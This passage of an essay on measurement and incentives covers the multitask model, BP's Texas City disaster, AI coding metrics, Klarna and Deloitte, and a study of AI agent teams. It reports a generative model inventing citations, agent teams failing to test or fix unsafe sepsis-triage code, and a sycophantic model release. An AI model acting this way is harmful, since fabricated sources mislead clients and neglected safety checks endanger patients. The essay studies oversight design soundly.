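If each extra hour on bug reports takes half an hour from looking for faults, the best bonus is 60 − 80 × 0.5, or $20. If it takes a full hour, the result is −$20, so the company does best to pay no bonus. Errors in counting make pay depend partly on luck, which reduces the best bonus further when workers dislike risk.

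In the model's most extreme case, the worker finds an hour on either task equally tiring, so even a small bonus for the measured task draws all the effort to it. If the work is worthless unless some effort goes into the unmeasured task, a fixed wage is best. This conclusion assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and divide their time as the employer asks.

The pattern of pay in fast-food chains is consistent with the model but doesn't rule out other explanations. Franchisees keep at least 90% of their restaurant's sales revenue, while managers of very similar company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. According to Holmstrom and Milgrom, franchisees can have strong incentives to sell because they also own the restaurant's long-term value and have a reason to protect it. A salaried manager with the same incentives might neglect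 that value.

The model also suggests that an employer can keep bonuses by giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the others to someone else. Rewarding the first person then takes no effort away from the second person's work. The tasks can't be split this way when one person controls both, as when a worker can always work faster by taking less care.

### Results, procedures and shared norms

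An employer that can't reward results needs some other way to direct the work. Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, argues that the choice depends on whether managers can measure results and whether they understand how the work produces them:

| | Managers understand the process | Managers don't understand the process |
|---|---|---|
| They can measure results | Results or procedures (the Apollo Moon programme) | Results (a fashion boutique) |
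| They can't measure results well | Procedures (a tin-can factory) | Shared norms (a research laboratory) |

Nobody can write rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but a boutique's owner can count sales and markdowns. In a can factory, a supervisor who sees every step done correctly knows that the cans will be good. A laboratory can't use either kind of check, since it may take up to fifty years to find out whether a discovery was valuable. The laboratory therefore selects people carefully and relies on values they have absorbed through long training and professional customs.

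Apollo could have relied on results, because everyone would know whether the astronauts came back. But a single failure would have been unacceptable, so the programme had hundreds of ground controllers check each step. AI developers may also face failures that they can't accept, but they don't know which steps reliably produce a safe model. Much of their safety work therefore resembles the laboratory's.

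Shared norms are a fragile form of control. Ouchi warns that they work poorly when staff turnover is high or people's backgrounds vary, and that a group whose commitment weakens can go far off course before anyone corrects it. Ouchi (1980), in *Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans*, adds that they work efficiently when people's goals are similar. This seriously limits their use for controlling AI agents, because developers are often unsure whether an agent's goals match their own.

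### The refinery with improving injury rates

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former US secretary of state James Baker, then examined all five of the company's American refineries. The panel distinguished personal safety (slips, falls and vehicle accidents) from process safety (leaks, fires and explosions).

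Before the accident, BP judged process safety mainly by injury rates. Those rates had been improving, and managers mistook this for a sign that they had the risk of a major accident under control. Suppose a refinery has 40 minor injuries a year and a 1% annual chance of an explosion. Its managers put in better handrails, which halves the injuries, but postpone repairs, which raises the annual chance of an explosion to 4%. The injury record now looks twice as good, and there is a 66% chance that the refinery will go ten years without an explosion that would reveal the higher risk.

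BP had better information. It tracked some measures relevant to process safety but, according to the panel, apparently didn't understand or accept what they indicated. Auditors kept finding the same problems, and equipment inspections were overdue. Between 1994 and 2004, the unit that later exploded had eight serious incidents involving its system for venting excess material, and managers investigated only three.

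BP's reporting system also weakened these warnings. Staff combined figures from different refineries as they passed them up the company, so senior managers did not see each refinery's figures separately. BP had many people working on process safety but no senior leader dedicated to it in its refining business. Plant managers had wide discretion but no clearly defined responsibilities for process safety, and they changed jobs often.

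The workplace safety regulator, OSHA, had a similar weakness. A U.S. Chemical Safety Board investigation, quoted by CBS News, found that OSHA had concentrated on sites with high injury rates and paid less attention to rare catastrophes. It was therefore less likely to inspect a refinery with few falls, whatever the state of the equipment.

Texas City is better evidence of false confidence than of the diverted effort in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. The panel did not investigate the cause of the explosion, and it lacked the information to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld safety funding to cut costs. The Chemical Safety Board did blame cost-cutting for leaving the refinery vulnerable, but nobody showed that work on preventing falls had taken time from maintaining equipment. So a measure can do harm even when nobody neglects other work to raise the score, because managers who trust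 the measure stop looking for problems elsewhere.

### Much more code, somewhat more software

Companies that adopt AI also have to choose what to count. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, comparing those who started using AI tools with similar developers who didn't. They counted commits, the sets of changes that developers save to a project. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous ones.

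The gains shrank at each later stage. Developers with a 180% gain in commits started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, the versions that people can install and use. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in the number of new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no rise in total use.

They attribute the difference to the human work that remains between writing code and releasing it. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is only 0.25. A simple formula with that elasticity and equal weights shows what this implies:

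output = (½ × AI effort^−3 + ½ × human effort^−3)^(−1/3)

If human and AI effort both start at 1 and AI effort rises to 2.8, a gain of 180%, output rises by about 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%, because the work still needs human effort. The equal weights are only an illustration, but the formula shows why a large gain in one step can add little to the finished product.

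A company that rewarded commits would see a 180% improvement and might conclude that its engineers had become almost three times as productive. Releases are a better measure, but one release may contain far more than another. New apps may need time to find users, so the flat usage figures could improve later. The engineers in He and colleagues' study met their employer's target for code changes, but meeting it doesn't show how much more their customers got.

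### Two reversals

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. The company said customers resolved their issues in under two minutes, down from eleven, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%. Customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents. In May 2025, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach one.

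Klarna had measured more than cost, and its early figures on quality looked good. The averages may have hidden poor results on difficult cases. Suppose 90 of every 100 chats are simple, and customers rate the assistant 4.5 out of 5 on these and human agents 4.4. On the ten difficult chats, such as disputes over a payment, the assistant scores 3.1 and human agents score 4.0. Both then average 4.36, although the assistant does much worse where customers most need help. Giving simple questions to the assistant and difficult ones to human agents would separate tasks roughly as Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend.

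In the other case, an outsider noticed the problem. The consulting firm Deloitte charged the Australian government about A$440,000 for a report on a computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients. After the government published the report in 2025, Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, spotted references to academic works that didn't exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, disclosed that it had used a generative AI model, and agreed to refund the final payment.

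Deloitte's report cited works that do not exist, and neither the firm nor its client caught the errors before publication. Although it is hard to judge whether advice on a welfare system is sound, this part of the task was measurable, since anyone can check in minutes whether a book exists. Rudge knew the field well enough to find one of the titles implausible. A firm could avoid such mistakes by making one person responsible for opening every source, though this would not show whether the recommendations were good.

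### Teams of agents with nobody in charge of safety

Problems can also go unnoticed because everyone on a team leaves them to someone else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) found that this happens in teams of AI agents. In the main experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient.

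Those goals conflict. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 cost $500 each, so the average cost was at least $1,445 per patient, even with no false alarms. The researchers wanted to see how agents would balance the two goals, and they measured safety by the share of sepsis cases caught.

In some runs a single agent wrote the whole program, and in others a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' safety score was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models'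 gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from the same team's behaviour on another task.

Another AI model read the records of each run and noted whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in teams of Mythos Preview did each of these less often than an agent working alone. They tended to stay within their own part of the program even when they saw harm that a single agent would have tried to prevent. Following instructions closely is usually desirable, but in these teams it meant that no agent took responsibility for the whole program.

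Srinivasan and colleagues then estimated how much of each set-up's advantage over the ordinary team came from testing, noticing and fixing. The figures combine all five models:

| Set-up | Gain in safety score over the ordinary team | Gain left after accounting for those behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points | 3.2 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 6.4 points |
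| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 14.4 points |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 points | 12.0 points |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage. The safety document, in which the manager set out safety requirements for the whole system, hardly changed whether agents tested the program, but it seems to have made their individual decisions more cautious. The lead and the document were the most reliable combination, probably because they helped in different ways.

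Review by separate agents, the other coders or the manager did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the complete system. Neither did having coders report safety concerns to the manager, or making every coder personally responsible for the whole system. A group chat helped somewhat with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

Shared responsibility failed even though every coder had the same permission as the safety lead to fix problems in other agents' work. The other coders only had to fix problems they observed, while the lead had to make sure that the finished system met the safety goal, which meant looking for problems. The experiment can't separate the benefit of this wider duty from the benefit of having a single agent in charge.

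The evidence is weaker outside the sepsis task. In the news recommendation task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. In a test with consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised teams running Opus 4.1 above the level of a single agent, but most of the other models had only small gaps to close. All the models tested were made by Anthropic. The safety score also leaves out cost, so a lead that insisted on treating every patient would have scored perfectly.

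Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that only one person should be responsible for each task, but for a different reason. In their model, two people who share a task both have to accept the risk that comes with a bonus for it. AI agents get no such bonus, so the experiment doesn't confirm the model, even though both support the same rule.

### Habits that work without a score

A company can follow that rule by making one person responsible for the safety of a whole system, including the parts that no single team covers. The BP panel recommended clearer accountability at every level of management, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board called on the company to add a director with expertise in process safety. The person responsible needs authority over other people's work, as the agents' safety lead had. Their salary also shouldn't depend on how much the company ships, because that would give them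 a reason to neglect work that isn't measured.

That person also needs the power to stop work on judgement alone. OpenAI's launch of a sycophantic update despite testers' unease showed the need for this. A company that requires a measurement before it will delay a release can stop only for dangers that someone already knows how to measure. Some delays will turn out to have been unnecessary, so the company could record the reason for each one and check later whether the worry was justified. It should avoid rewarding or penalising people for the number of delays, because that would make the number another target.

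Process safety engineers also use leading indicators, which track the condition of safeguards before an accident. At a refinery, these include overdue inspections and alarms that don't work. An AI company could track how many of its agents' actions went unmonitored, how long known gaps in its safeguards stay open, and how many warnings nobody has followed up. Such figures could reveal problems like the gap in a safeguard that Anthropic failed to notice for eleven months. Senior managers need to see the figures for each system separately, because an average can hide the worst one. Paying staff bonuses for improving the figures would be risky, because they can close a warning without investigating it.

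Rewarding people for meeting targets fails in open-ended work when the same people are also responsible for things the targets leave out. A company can keep these rewards for measurable tasks that it can separate from the rest, and pay a fixed salary for the other work. This protects people only if the person responsible for the unmeasured work can recognise a problem and stop the work without a measurement to prove it.
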